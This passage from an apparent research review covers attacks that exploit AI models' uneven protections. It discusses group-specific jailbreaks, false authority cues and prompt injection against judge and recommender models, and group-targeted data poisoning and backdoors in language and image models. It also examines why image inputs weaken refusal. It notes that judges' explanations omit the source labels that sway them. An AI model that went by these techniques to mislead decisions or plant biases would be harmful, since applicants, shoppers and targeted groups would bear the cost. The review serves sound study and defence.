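Unequal refusal can also help an attacker abuse the groups that a model protects well. Khorramrouz and Levy had Llama 3.1 70B write abuse of a group it would target, then asked it to adapt the text to a group it had refused to target. Two annotators reviewed 500 attempts; one counted 94% as successes and the other 85%. They disagreed mostly over rewrites that had softened the abuse.

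The experiment covered one model, and an attacker could do much of this rewriting by hand. Khorramrouz and Levy attribute the weakness to selective refusal, but they did not test whether Llama would adapt abusive text from another source just as readily. If so, the weakness comes from how the model handles editing tasks, and equal refusal rates across groups would not fix it.

### Earlier tests with other jailbreaks

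*Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared gender, racial and religious bias in ten older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The study used 100 prompts for each type of bias and three kinds of jailbreak, and found that the models were generally most vulnerable to attacks involving gender bias.

Much of that difference existed before any attack. GPT-4's answers to the gender prompts were biased 7% of the time without a jailbreak and 14% with the most effective of the three jailbreaks. The rate rose from zero to 4% for religion and from zero to 3% for race. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the most effective attack added 8 percentage points for gender, 7 for race and 10 for religion, so gender was not especially easy to attack.

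The prompts also differed. One gender prompt was a request for a question that assumes a stereotype, while one race prompt was a request for examples of an ethnic group's supposed laziness. A model may rate the gender request as less harmful. The categories also describe kinds of prejudice rather than particular victims, since a sexist answer can demean women or men.

As in the BiasJailbreak study, the attack success rate depends on how success is defined. Under one attack, 77% of GPT-4's answers about race contained no stock refusal phrase, but a judge model rated only 2% of them as biased.

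*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models* (Cantini, Orsino and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of bias. Its test set, *CLEAR-Bias*, has 4,400 prompts on age, disability, ethnicity, gender, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, and on three combinations of these. The prompts come from only 20 base requests per category, expanded with seven jailbreak techniques, so one unusual base request can affect 5% of a category's score. Brito and colleagues also object that fixed templates let a model detect the attack pattern without detecting the harm.

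The three studies disagree about the effect of model size, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a model protects people. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models were often more susceptible. Cantini and colleagues found that some small models were safer than larger ones, and suggest that training and architecture may matter more than scale. In MiJaBench, larger Qwen models resisted more attacks overall but protected different groups less equally.

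### Newer models

No published jailbreak test that compares target groups seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. Nine of the 14 models in MiJaBench have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and its two commercial models were already old when the results appeared. Its prompts are also synthetic, so real abusers may ask for different things in different ways.

The nearest recent evidence comes from *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked GPT-5.2 to complete sentences about different groups in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 prompts in English, 104 of them about race or ethnicity. The refusal rate was 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". It refused none in Swahili, and a Gemini model refused none in either language. The prompts asked for sentence completions rather than abuse, so some refusals may have been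 mistaken. But they show that a fairly recent model still refused at different rates depending on the group named and the language.

### The speaker and the victim

A model can protect some marginalised groups poorly and still refuse less when a user claims a marginalised identity, as Lee and Seong found. Lee and Seong changed who was asking, while Brito and colleagues changed who would be harmed. The same model could be lenient with a user who claims to be disabled and asks for help with fraud, and also be bad at recognising abuse of disabled people.

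The joke experiment makes it possible to separate the two effects, because the researchers also sent each request with no speaker. They define the speaker effect as:

speaker effect = R(speaker, target) − R(no speaker, target)

where R is the refusal rate. On GPT-4o, refusals were 43.8 points higher when a skinny speaker joked about a fat person than when the roles were reversed. Naming the skinny speaker had lowered refusals of jokes about fat people by 10 points, and naming the fat speaker had lowered refusals of jokes about skinny people by 1.25. Without any speaker, the gap between the two targets was therefore 43.8 + 10 − 1.25, or about 52.5 points. The difference in targets explains the whole asymmetry, and naming the speakers actually reduced it.

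The same calculation gives a gap between targets of about 34 points on both Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner, 39 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2.5 on Grok 4. These figures compare only one pair of groups, and the gaps may differ for other pairs.

The speaker's identity has a much larger effect when the speaker and target belong to the same group. Naming a Black speaker cut GPT-4o's refusals of jokes about Black people by 35 points, and naming a white speaker cut its refusals of jokes about white people by almost as much. An attacker might therefore weaken a group's protection by claiming to belong to it, whether or not the group is marginalised. But half of the requests were for harmless jokes, so some of the drop may be fewer false refusals.

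## Can an attacker steer or plant bias in automated decisions?

Yes, but some methods work much better than others. When a model ranks products, scores CVs or checks faces, an attacker only needs a favourable decision, and the request may contain nothing the model would refuse. In experiments, a made-up endorsement in a product description or CV often changed which option the model chose, while changing the applicant's name had far less effect. Researchers have also planted biases through training data, but in laboratory systems rather than products in use.

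### Swaying a judge model

A judge model typically reads two answers to the same question and picks one as better. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to reward them in training, so someone who knows what sways the judge may be able to win with a worse answer.

In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran a set of known bias tests on two judge models from 2024 and five from 2026. Each test changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Because models sometimes change their verdicts by chance, the researchers also sent the original prompts twice and calculated:

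excess = (share of verdicts that differ with the change) − (share that differ when the same prompt is repeated)

Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 on GPT-4o, but at most 6 on the 2026 models. An attacker who gets their answer placed first therefore gains very little when a 2026 model is the judge.

The table covers three other cues, all meant to help the worse answer. Each figure is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked that answer.

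| Judge model | Padding | Fake citation | Claimed majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +12 | +17 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −13 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −36 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −19 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −14 | +7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −22 | +9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −22 | +5 |

All three cues worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the 2026 models, padding didn't help the attacker and fake citations backfired. Some of the citations were absurd, including a Nelson Mandela quotation about birds leaving the nest. That may be why they backfired, and more believable fakes might work better.

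An attacker who can edit a rival's answer could use this distrust to make the model less likely to pick it. When the fake citation was on the better answer, GPT-6.1 Sol picked that answer 27% of the time, down from 59%. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced its success from 94% to 18%, although the rewriting may also have made it less clear. Few attackers can edit a competitor's text, so this attack is less practical than adding something to their own.

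Some of the older weaknesses return in typed decision models, which output a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. A typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 judge model, which gives companies a strong reason to switch. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare's Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. The worse answer gained 26 and 27 points with these two models when it claimed majority support, compared with 9 with Qwen itself. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the extra training, the request format or the missing explanation is responsible.

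An attacker can use formatting to sway a judge model without making a false claim. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five somewhat older judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

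The effect of length depended on the judge. On the same kind of scale, Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers by 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones by 0.12. One passage of Soumik's paper says that every judge preferred concise answers, which these figures contradict. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found similar weaknesses in judges that also read images, which were more vulnerable to length than to order.

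A label saying where an answer came from can also sway judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges ranked answers labelled as an expert's highest, then those labelled as an ordinary person's, then those labelled as a language model's. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label, so an operator checking the explanations for manipulation would miss it.

### False claims in shopping and hiring

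Sellers and job applicants write some of the text a recommender reads, so they can try to steer it without access to the model. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested what a seller could gain by lying. They gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. With neutral descriptions, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

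The researchers then added persuasive wording to an invented brand's description. Without it, an invented brand won about 4% of comparisons with the real one. With a moderate claim of authority, such as a fabricated clinical trial, it won 55% on Claude Sonnet, 69% on GPT-4o-mini and 99% on Gemini 3 Flash. With a claim of scarcity, it won only 11.6% overall. Chu and Hou estimate that the authority claim had the same effect as adding 0.17 stars to the product's rating.

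Making the false authority claims more aggressive raised the success rate to 92.5% on GPT-4o-mini but cut it to 8.8% on Claude. The advantage also depended on competitors not making such claims. When all nine invented brands made them, the models went back to the real brand 93.8% of the time.

Products with identical specifications are the easiest case for an attacker. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop from real Amazon listings with different prices, ratings and reviews. Their shopping agents viewed a page of eight products and chose one. They then told a second model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing features.

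The rewritten product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points on Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 on GPT-4.1 and 4.8 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gain was 23.6 points, but three quarters of the rewrites produced no significant change. These modest gains are probably a better guide to what honest rewording can achieve, but they don't measure how well a fabricated trial would work in the same shop.

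Someone who controls the shop can do more, by adding badges or changing where products appear. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to 24.3% on Claude, 19.9% on GPT-4.1 and 42.6% on Gemini. Position also affected selection, and telling the agents to ignore it made little difference. But the favoured positions differed between models, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. An attacker relying on position would therefore have to keep testing the model.

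*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to hiring and the review of scientific papers. Each task had one best option and several slightly worse ones. The researchers added a false cue to a worse option and measured how often the model still chose the best one.

In the hiring task, a fake recommendation from an authority such as a chief executive reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 41.5%, and GPT-4o's from 82.0% to 73.5%. In the shopping task, false sales figures lowered the accuracy of all four leading models by 18.5 to 24.5 points. In the paper review task, a prestigious affiliation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 95% to 57% according to the results table, but by only 32.5 points according to the text.

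The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on CVs with no added cue ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% between tests that should have been much the same. Still, authority claims reduced accuracy for every leading model in all three settings.

The same experiment included a prompt injection that explicitly told the model to choose the worse option. In the shopping task, Gemini 3 Pro resisted the injection, and its accuracy rose from 92.5% to 97.0%. False sales figures, however, reduced its accuracy from 84.0% to 55.5%. Evidently, a model trained to ignore commands in a product listing can still accept false claims there. A filter that searches for commands would also miss a false sales figure.

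These attacks work mainly when the options are closely matched. When the best applicant beat the others on only one of three criteria, a false authority claim cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. When the best applicant was ahead on two, accuracy stayed at about 99%. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern with typed decision models. In most of their tests, a cue reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This limits the attack, but crowded markets have many closely matched applicants and products.

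All three studies used commercial models in tasks the researchers built, so the results may not carry over to deployed shopping or hiring products, which may verify claims or add other checks.

### Changing the name on a CV

An applicant could instead try to exploit a bias for or against a group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether this would help by sending fourteen models pairs of CVs that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs, answering yes or no on whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

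GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in the small Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes to the training done after the main run reversed the bias. But they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after that training.

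Leaving the name off a CV doesn't reliably help an applicant either. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant's CV lower with a name than without one, while a Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant's CV higher with a name. An applicant would have to know which model the employer used before deciding whether to include a name.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested more kinds of decision and found even less evidence of demographic bias that an attacker could exploit. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places out of four, roughly twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, although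 the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

The models nearly always identified a comparison of identical applications as a test, and they ranked the applicants equally. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the racial comparison among applications of different quality. Their result is strongest for hiring, because effects of the size an earlier study reported could have gone undetected in the lending and triage rankings.

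A false name therefore looks much less useful to an attacker than a false achievement. The experiments measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a few points is a small gain for applying under someone else's name. The same few points could still matter a great deal to the people a biased employer screens out.

### Choosing the group a system misses

Face verifiers, deepfake detectors and content moderators can make more mistakes for some groups than others. An attacker can benefit if the mistakes help the attack and the attacker can choose among groups. A fraudster who would accept any account can choose one from a group where those mistakes are more common, while someone trying to enter a particular person's account can't choose that person's group.

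The best-known figures for face recognition are historical and come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms. An impostor needs a false match, in which the system accepts two different people as the same person. In their tests, false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With many algorithms, rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans.

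To see what a hundredfold gap could mean, suppose a system falsely matches one pair in 100,000 for the best-protected group and one in 1,000 for the worst. The gap is within the published range, while the starting rate is only an illustration. If an attacker tries n faces from the account holder's group, and each has an independent chance p of a false match, then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

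An attacker who tries 1,000 faces has about a 1% chance of a false match for the best-protected group and 63% for the worst-protected. A real system should block an account long before the thousandth attempt, and may check that a live person is in front of the camera. The attacker would also need to know which algorithm the system uses, because several developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces.

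An attacker using deepfakes may be able to choose whose face to imitate or invent. Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, found gaps of up to 10.7 percentage points between racial and gender groups in the error rates of three older detectors. Those rates include false alarms as well as missed fakes. Only missed fakes would help the attacker, and the gap in those could be larger or smaller.

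In content moderation, someone who wants to cause outrage and doesn't mind which group suffers can also choose a group whose abuse the model misses. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* showed that changing only the group's name can change whether a model classifies a sentence as hateful. Attackers may also be able to use a model that wrongly flags harmless posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that older classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Someone who wanted to silence those users could report their posts and hope that the classifier removed them.

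These attacks are plausible, but there seems to be no published case of an attacker choosing a group because of its error rate. The studies measured errors on test collections and did not include an attacker searching for the group with the highest error rate.

### How poisoning can target one group

An attacker who can tamper with training data may be able to create a bias that wasn't there before. In a system that approves or rejects applications, data poisoning aimed at one group works roughly like this:

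1. The attacker adds or changes a small share of the training examples, so that membership of the group, or something associated with it, goes along with rejection.
2. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error on all the examples, including the false ones.
3. The boundary between approval and rejection moves in the region where the group's applications lie, and the model rejects more of its qualified members.
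4. Applications from other groups lie mostly elsewhere, so their results change little.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage because it averages over everyone. Suppose an attacker targets a group that makes up 500 of 10,000 applicants, and the model is initially right about 90% of applicants in every group. If poisoning reduces accuracy for the targeted group to 70%, the model makes 100 more mistakes about those 500 people, but overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89%. A developer who checks only overall accuracy might miss the drop, but would see it by checking each group separately.

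*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) is one of two earlier papers that established this line of research. It presents a method for calculating which false training examples would most increase the difference in outcomes between groups. In tests on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants, the method worked whether the attacker knew the model or designed the examples on a substitute model. In both cases the attacker had to be able to add training data.

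*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2021) added two methods. One places false training examples close to chosen real ones to shift the classifier's decision boundary past the real ones. The other strengthens the statistical link between group membership and the decision, and lets the attacker balance unfairness against damage to accuracy. An attack can therefore do little damage to overall accuracy, especially when the group is small, but this isn't guaranteed. These experiments also used classifiers the researchers had trained themselves.

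### Planted bias in language models and image generators

An attacker has more ways to hide a bias in a language model. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which could be an ordinary word or the name of a person or group. Tests that don't include the trigger will miss the backdoor.

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2024), Yan, Yadav and colleagues poisoned 52 examples, or 0.1% of the data used to train a model to follow instructions. The share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from zero to 40%. The trigger was the subject of the question, which could be a demographic group instead of a politician. The attacker needed to contribute to the training data, and the researchers attacked their own copy of an open-weight model.

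*Your RAG is Unfair* (2025) describes an attack that directly targets groups, in systems that search a collection of documents before answering. The attacker first tampers with the component that matches questions to documents, so that it associates a group with a stereotype, and later adds documents that reinforce the association. The victim must adopt the compromised component, and the attacker must be able to add documents to the collection. The paper tested the attack on research systems.

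The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor may not grow much with the size of the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough for all of them, although the largest models learned from far more text. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, so it remains unclear whether a subtle group bias would be as easy to plant. An attacker would need to publish text that a developer later collected, but would not need access to the developer's computers.

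Planted bias in an image generator can affect whatever the user leaves unspecified. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor may not notice that the model has started producing doctors of a particular race or age, because the picture still matches the request. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) used backdoors to make chosen features four to eight times as common, at an estimated cost of $12 to $18. In their attack, the attacker tampers with the data used to adapt an existing model. They tested modified copies of open models.

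Ordinary training can also change what influences a model's decisions. Tang and colleagues trained two open-weight models on only 50 hiring tasks to make them resist false cues, and accuracy improved in most of the tests. They warn that an attacker could use similar training to make a model favour such cues, but they didn't test this. None of these poisoning experiments altered a deployed product. The best-known public cases of corrupted chatbots did involve systems already in use: Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok, whose instructions were altered.

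## Why does refusal learned from text fail when the request includes an image?

Models usually keep the ability to refuse, but a harmful request that includes an image often fails to trigger it. The best evidence comes from experiments on small open-weight models, where changing the models' internal states restored refusals. Researchers still disagree about why requests with images fail to trigger refusal, and the answer may differ between older and newer models.

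### One request in two forms

In the MMAligner study, published in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues took 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set that has each request in two forms. One is typed text. In the other, a picture carries part of the meaning, for example in a caption that names the harmful activity, and the typed text only refers to the picture. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused and the fall in percentage points.

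| Model | Text only | With image | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

The refusal rate fell by an average of 31.6 points for the four open-weight models, which are listed first in the table. Refusals nearly disappeared in LLaVA-1.5 and fell by about a third in the two commercial models.

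The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Zhang and colleagues later tested the unrepaired models on what appear to be 772 of the same image requests. LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.39% of them, or about 196, although the table implies only six refusals among all 972. LLaVA-NeXT refused 29.15% in the later test, which would leave almost no gap between its refusal rates for the two forms of request. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the scoring may have changed between tests.

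A fall in refusals would also mean little if the models had misunderstood the image version. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, whether the two forms of each request had the same intent. The judges said yes for 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs. But the published instructions say that the judges will see only the text part of the image version. If they never saw the images, it's hard to see how they could match the two forms so reliably.

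In the other, more convincing check, GPT-5.4-mini compared the open models' answers to image requests with the original typed requests. On average, 61% of the answers fully addressed the original request, 31% partly addressed it, and only 7% were off topic, so the models had mostly understood what the user wanted. A partial answer may be of little use to an attacker, though, and LLaVA-NeXT fully addressed the request in only 25% of its answers that were checked.

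### Is the image or the rewording to blame?

When a test moves a harmful phrase into a picture, it also removes the phrase from the typed text. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that such tests can't show whether the image or the altered wording caused the failure. A picture may also convey an abstract harm, such as fraud, less clearly than words do.

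In one test, researchers kept the harmful wording in the typed text and added an image. On LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, even a blank image raised the jailbreak success rate by 28.13% on one set of requests. This is good evidence that the mere presence of an image can weaken refusal in that model.

Newer models mostly behave differently from older ones. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, combining 472 harmful intents with several kinds of typed question and image. When the typed question was openly harmful, adding a harmful image made little difference to how often most models refused. Qwen2.5-VL was an exception, and its refusals fell from 90.7% to 76.9%. The smallest Qwen3-VL model refused more often with any image than with none. Similarly, in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attaching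 a blank picture lowered attack success on commercial models.

The gap was clearer when the typed question was neutral and only the image was harmful. The ten models refused between 10.4% and 93.4% of these requests when the image showed a harmful scene. Every model refused more often when the image contained the harmful request as written words, with rates from 61.7% to 100%.

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mostly on text, including text the model reads from an image. That seems right for these models, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because a written request is more explicit than a scene with a neutral question. They also selected intents that models already refused reliably as text, so the results may not extend to borderline requests.

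### Finding the refusal boundary

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a vector for every token. Zhang and colleagues use the last token's vector, e(x), as a summary of the request x. They look for a direction in the space of these vectors that corresponds to refusal.

Researchers find a direction, d, by comparing safe typed requests with unsafe typed requests that the model refused. The direction is the main difference between the two sets, measured at the layer where they differ most.

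Zhang and colleagues then push the vectors of 20 safe requests along d and find the smallest push that makes the model refuse each one. The median of these pushes is the boundary, τ. They measure τ separately for typed requests and for requests with images, because the two kinds have vectors that start in different places. They call the boundary text-derived, but only the direction comes from text.

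For a request with an image, the calculation is:

s(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d

distance past the boundary = s(x) − τ

Here μ is the average vector for safe requests with images, and d has length one. The dot means we multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add the results. The request is on the refusal side if the distance is positive and on the answering side if it is negative.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this works. Suppose μ = (1, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. A harmful image request produces the vector (4, 3). Subtracting μ gives (3, 2), so:

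s(x) = 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

The distance is 3.4 − 5 = −1.6, so the model is likely to answer. A second harmful request produces (5, 5), for which s(x) is 5.6. This point is 0.6 past the boundary, so the model is likely to refuse. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of unsafe typed requests were on the refusal side, compared with 42.59% of their image versions. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the share fell from 88.99% to 51.85%. In both LLaVA models, it fell from about 32% to almost zero.

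These shares match the models' behaviour fairly closely. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, refused 49.79% of the image requests. But it refused only 82% of the typed requests, about ten points fewer than expected from the boundary, so one measurement along one direction doesn't fully determine what the model will do.

### Changing the state to test the cause

Finding harmful image requests on the answering side doesn't prove that their position causes the model to answer, because the position could be a side effect of something else that controls refusal. A stronger test is to change the position without changing the request and see whether the model's response changes.

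Zhang and colleagues pushed each model's internal state toward the boundary on 50 harmless image requests, and the models refused 68% to 92% of them. A push of the same size in the opposite direction made them refuse at most 8%. A push at right angles to d caused no refusals in two models, but LLaVA-1.5 refused 4% of the requests and LLaVA-NeXT refused 18%.

Some of that effect follows from how the researchers defined the boundary. They set τ to the median size of push needed to make the model refuse a safe request, so a push of that size should work about half the time. The comparison between directions is therefore more informative than the high refusal rate, because it rules out the possibility that any push of that size makes the model refuse.

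The experiment shows that the refusal mechanism can operate with an image present. But it used harmless requests, so it doesn't show that models answer harmful ones because those requests lack the same push. Retraining the models to move harmful image requests past the boundary restored refusals to 99% on average, which comes closer to showing this. Retraining can also change other things, so it is a less precise test than a single push.

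Li and colleagues provide separate evidence that the parts of a model that help it refuse harmful text also help it refuse some harmful images. They identified between 48 and 130 units per model that contribute to refusing harmful text, well under 0.1% of the total. Fixing these units at the values they take for safe requests cut refusals of openly harmful typed requests by an average of 43 percentage points, and cut refusals by 20 points when the typed question was neutral and the image was harmful.

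The same search found no more than nine units per model for harmful images, and holding their values fixed had no consistent effect on new examples. Li and colleagues conclude that any visual safety mechanism is spread across many units. *SafeNexus* (2026), however, identified units that matter for several kinds of input, and masking them weakened refusal across those kinds. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also found moderate overlap between text and image units in a Qwen model. The studies selected units differently, which may explain the disagreement. All of their results are compatible with a partly shared mechanism.

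### A general shift of internal states

A broader explanation is that adding an image moves the model's internal state away from the states in which it learned to refuse. If so, even a blank or irrelevant image should weaken refusal, and models with a larger difference between how they represent images and text should be less safe.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) supports the second prediction. Models with a larger gap between image and text vectors were more likely to answer harmful requests. Narrowing the gap while the models learned to use images improved safety without any safety examples. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that the mismatch should persist at any model size because pictures and words contain different information. However, it does not show that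 removing the mismatch reduces failures, and it covers model failures in general.

The blank-image results are harder to explain by a general shift. A blank image weakened refusal in LLaVA-1.5, but it made little difference to most of the newer open models and strengthened refusal in some commercial ones. Different models may shift in different directions. That would fit all these results, but it would make the explanation much less useful for predicting what a new model will do.

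### Lost separation between requests

Another possible reason is that images make different requests look too similar inside the model. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests that a model refused with those it answered, using three open-weight models that accept text, images and sound. The more a request's internal state had drifted away from text, the more the two groups overlapped along the refusal direction, and the more often attacks succeeded.

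Their main experiment also helps to test Zhang and colleagues' account. They calculated the average drift, g, between the text and non-text versions of a request, then removed any part of g that lay along the refusal direction, r. They subtracted the remainder from the model's state h:

new state = h − λg, where g · r = 0

The number λ sets how much drift the correction removes. Since g is at right angles to r, the subtraction leaves the refusal score at that layer unchanged. Attack success still generally fell, so refusal must depend on more than the distance to the boundary at that layer. As the corrected state passed through later layers, it moved toward refusal, much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

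This suggests that drift interferes with later processing, even when it doesn't directly reduce the refusal score. The finding is still consistent with a boundary, because the harmful requests did eventually move toward the refusal side. The boundary could describe the last step of the failure, and drift could be part of the cause. The two teams also defined the refusal direction differently, so we can't compare their measurements directly. Removing too much drift damaged the models' ordinary abilities, presumably because some of it carries information about the image.

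Wei and colleagues provide evidence that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, contrary to a stronger version of this explanation. Simple classifiers could use LLaVA-1.5's internal states to separate harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests almost perfectly. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. Wei and colleagues propose that the model recognises the harm but enters a state that doesn't lead to refusal.

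Near-perfect classification is compatible with the overlap that Guo and colleagues found, because the classifiers could use every number in the state, while the overlap was along a single direction. Two groups can overlap in that direction and still be easy to separate in another. The classifiers' success doesn't prove that the model uses the same information to decide whether to refuse, and a safety warning may be a stock phrase. A better test would be to change only the information that the classifiers rely on and see whether the model starts refusing.

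### Visual meaning that arrives too late

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, argue that refusal fails because of timing. They found that some of the components most important for refusal are in the early layers, while the combined meaning of text and image becomes clear only in the middle layers. The model may therefore check for harm before it has fully processed the request.

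Disabling just five of the early components in each model raised attack success on previously refused requests by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 67 in MiniGPT-v2. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs became clearly distinguishable only around the 15th layer.

Other measurements also suggest a delay. *HiddenDetect* (2025) found that signs of refusal appeared later when a request included an image. *Innocence in the Crossfire* (2025) found that a LLaVA model barely separated toxic from harmless images before about the 21st layer. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) found that a group of layers in Llama 3.2 Vision separated harmful from harmless text but did not do the same for images.

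These findings show that image meaning develops late in some models, but they are weaker evidence that refusal has already failed by then. Disabling an early component can show that refusal depends on it, but later layers may still make the decision. In LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues found the largest difference between safe and refused typed requests at layer 23 of 32, so late visual information could still affect the decision.

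If timing is the main cause, giving the early layers information from later ones should restore refusal, while shifting their state by the same amount in an unrelated direction should not. Wang and colleagues passed information from the middle layers to the early ones and reported large safety gains. But their full method also included a separately trained detector of harmful requests, so its overall success doesn't show how much timing matters.

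### Too few images in safety training

The simplest explanation is that safety training contained too few harmful images. This is a version of mismatched generalization, the 2023 idea that a model can have abilities its safety training didn't cover. If this is right, refusal will fail on unfamiliar kinds of images even when the model understands them, and adding examples will mainly help with similar images.

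*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) applies this explanation to images that an attacker has split into pieces. The model can combine the pieces well enough to understand the whole, but its safety training usually uses complete images. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that developers left split images out of safety training, which they probably did.

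A shortage of examples can't fully explain the failure, because some corrections work without new ones. Guo and colleagues increased refusals by removing drift, without more safety training. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) improved safety on images and videos by strengthening a refusal direction found using text. These models could already refuse, but the original image requests didn't fully trigger that ability. The paper also found that the mismatch between images and text can cause false refusals, so a direction learned from text doesn't transfer perfectly.

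The MMAligner repair is less useful for deciding between the explanations. It involved training the models on 200 pairs of requests that included harmful images, which should also help if the problem were a shortage of examples. However, ordinary training on the same pairs raised refusals to only 67%, which suggests that targeting the boundary made a difference.

The lack of examples and the missed boundary may be stages of the same failure, because training on too few harmful images could leave the model's image states short of the boundary. To test this, researchers could train otherwise identical models on different amounts and kinds of harmful images, then test them on image formats that none had seen. If coverage is the main problem, refusals should improve mostly on formats close to the training examples. Correcting drift should help across formats, even without new examples, if drift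 is the main problem. Measuring the distance between the states and the boundary throughout training would show whether extra examples reduce it. None of these studies included that experiment.

### Do commercial models fail in the same way?

Applying these tests to a commercial model requires access to its internal states. Zhang and colleagues examined the internal states of only four open-weight models, each with 7 to 11 billion parameters. For GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, they saw only the answers.

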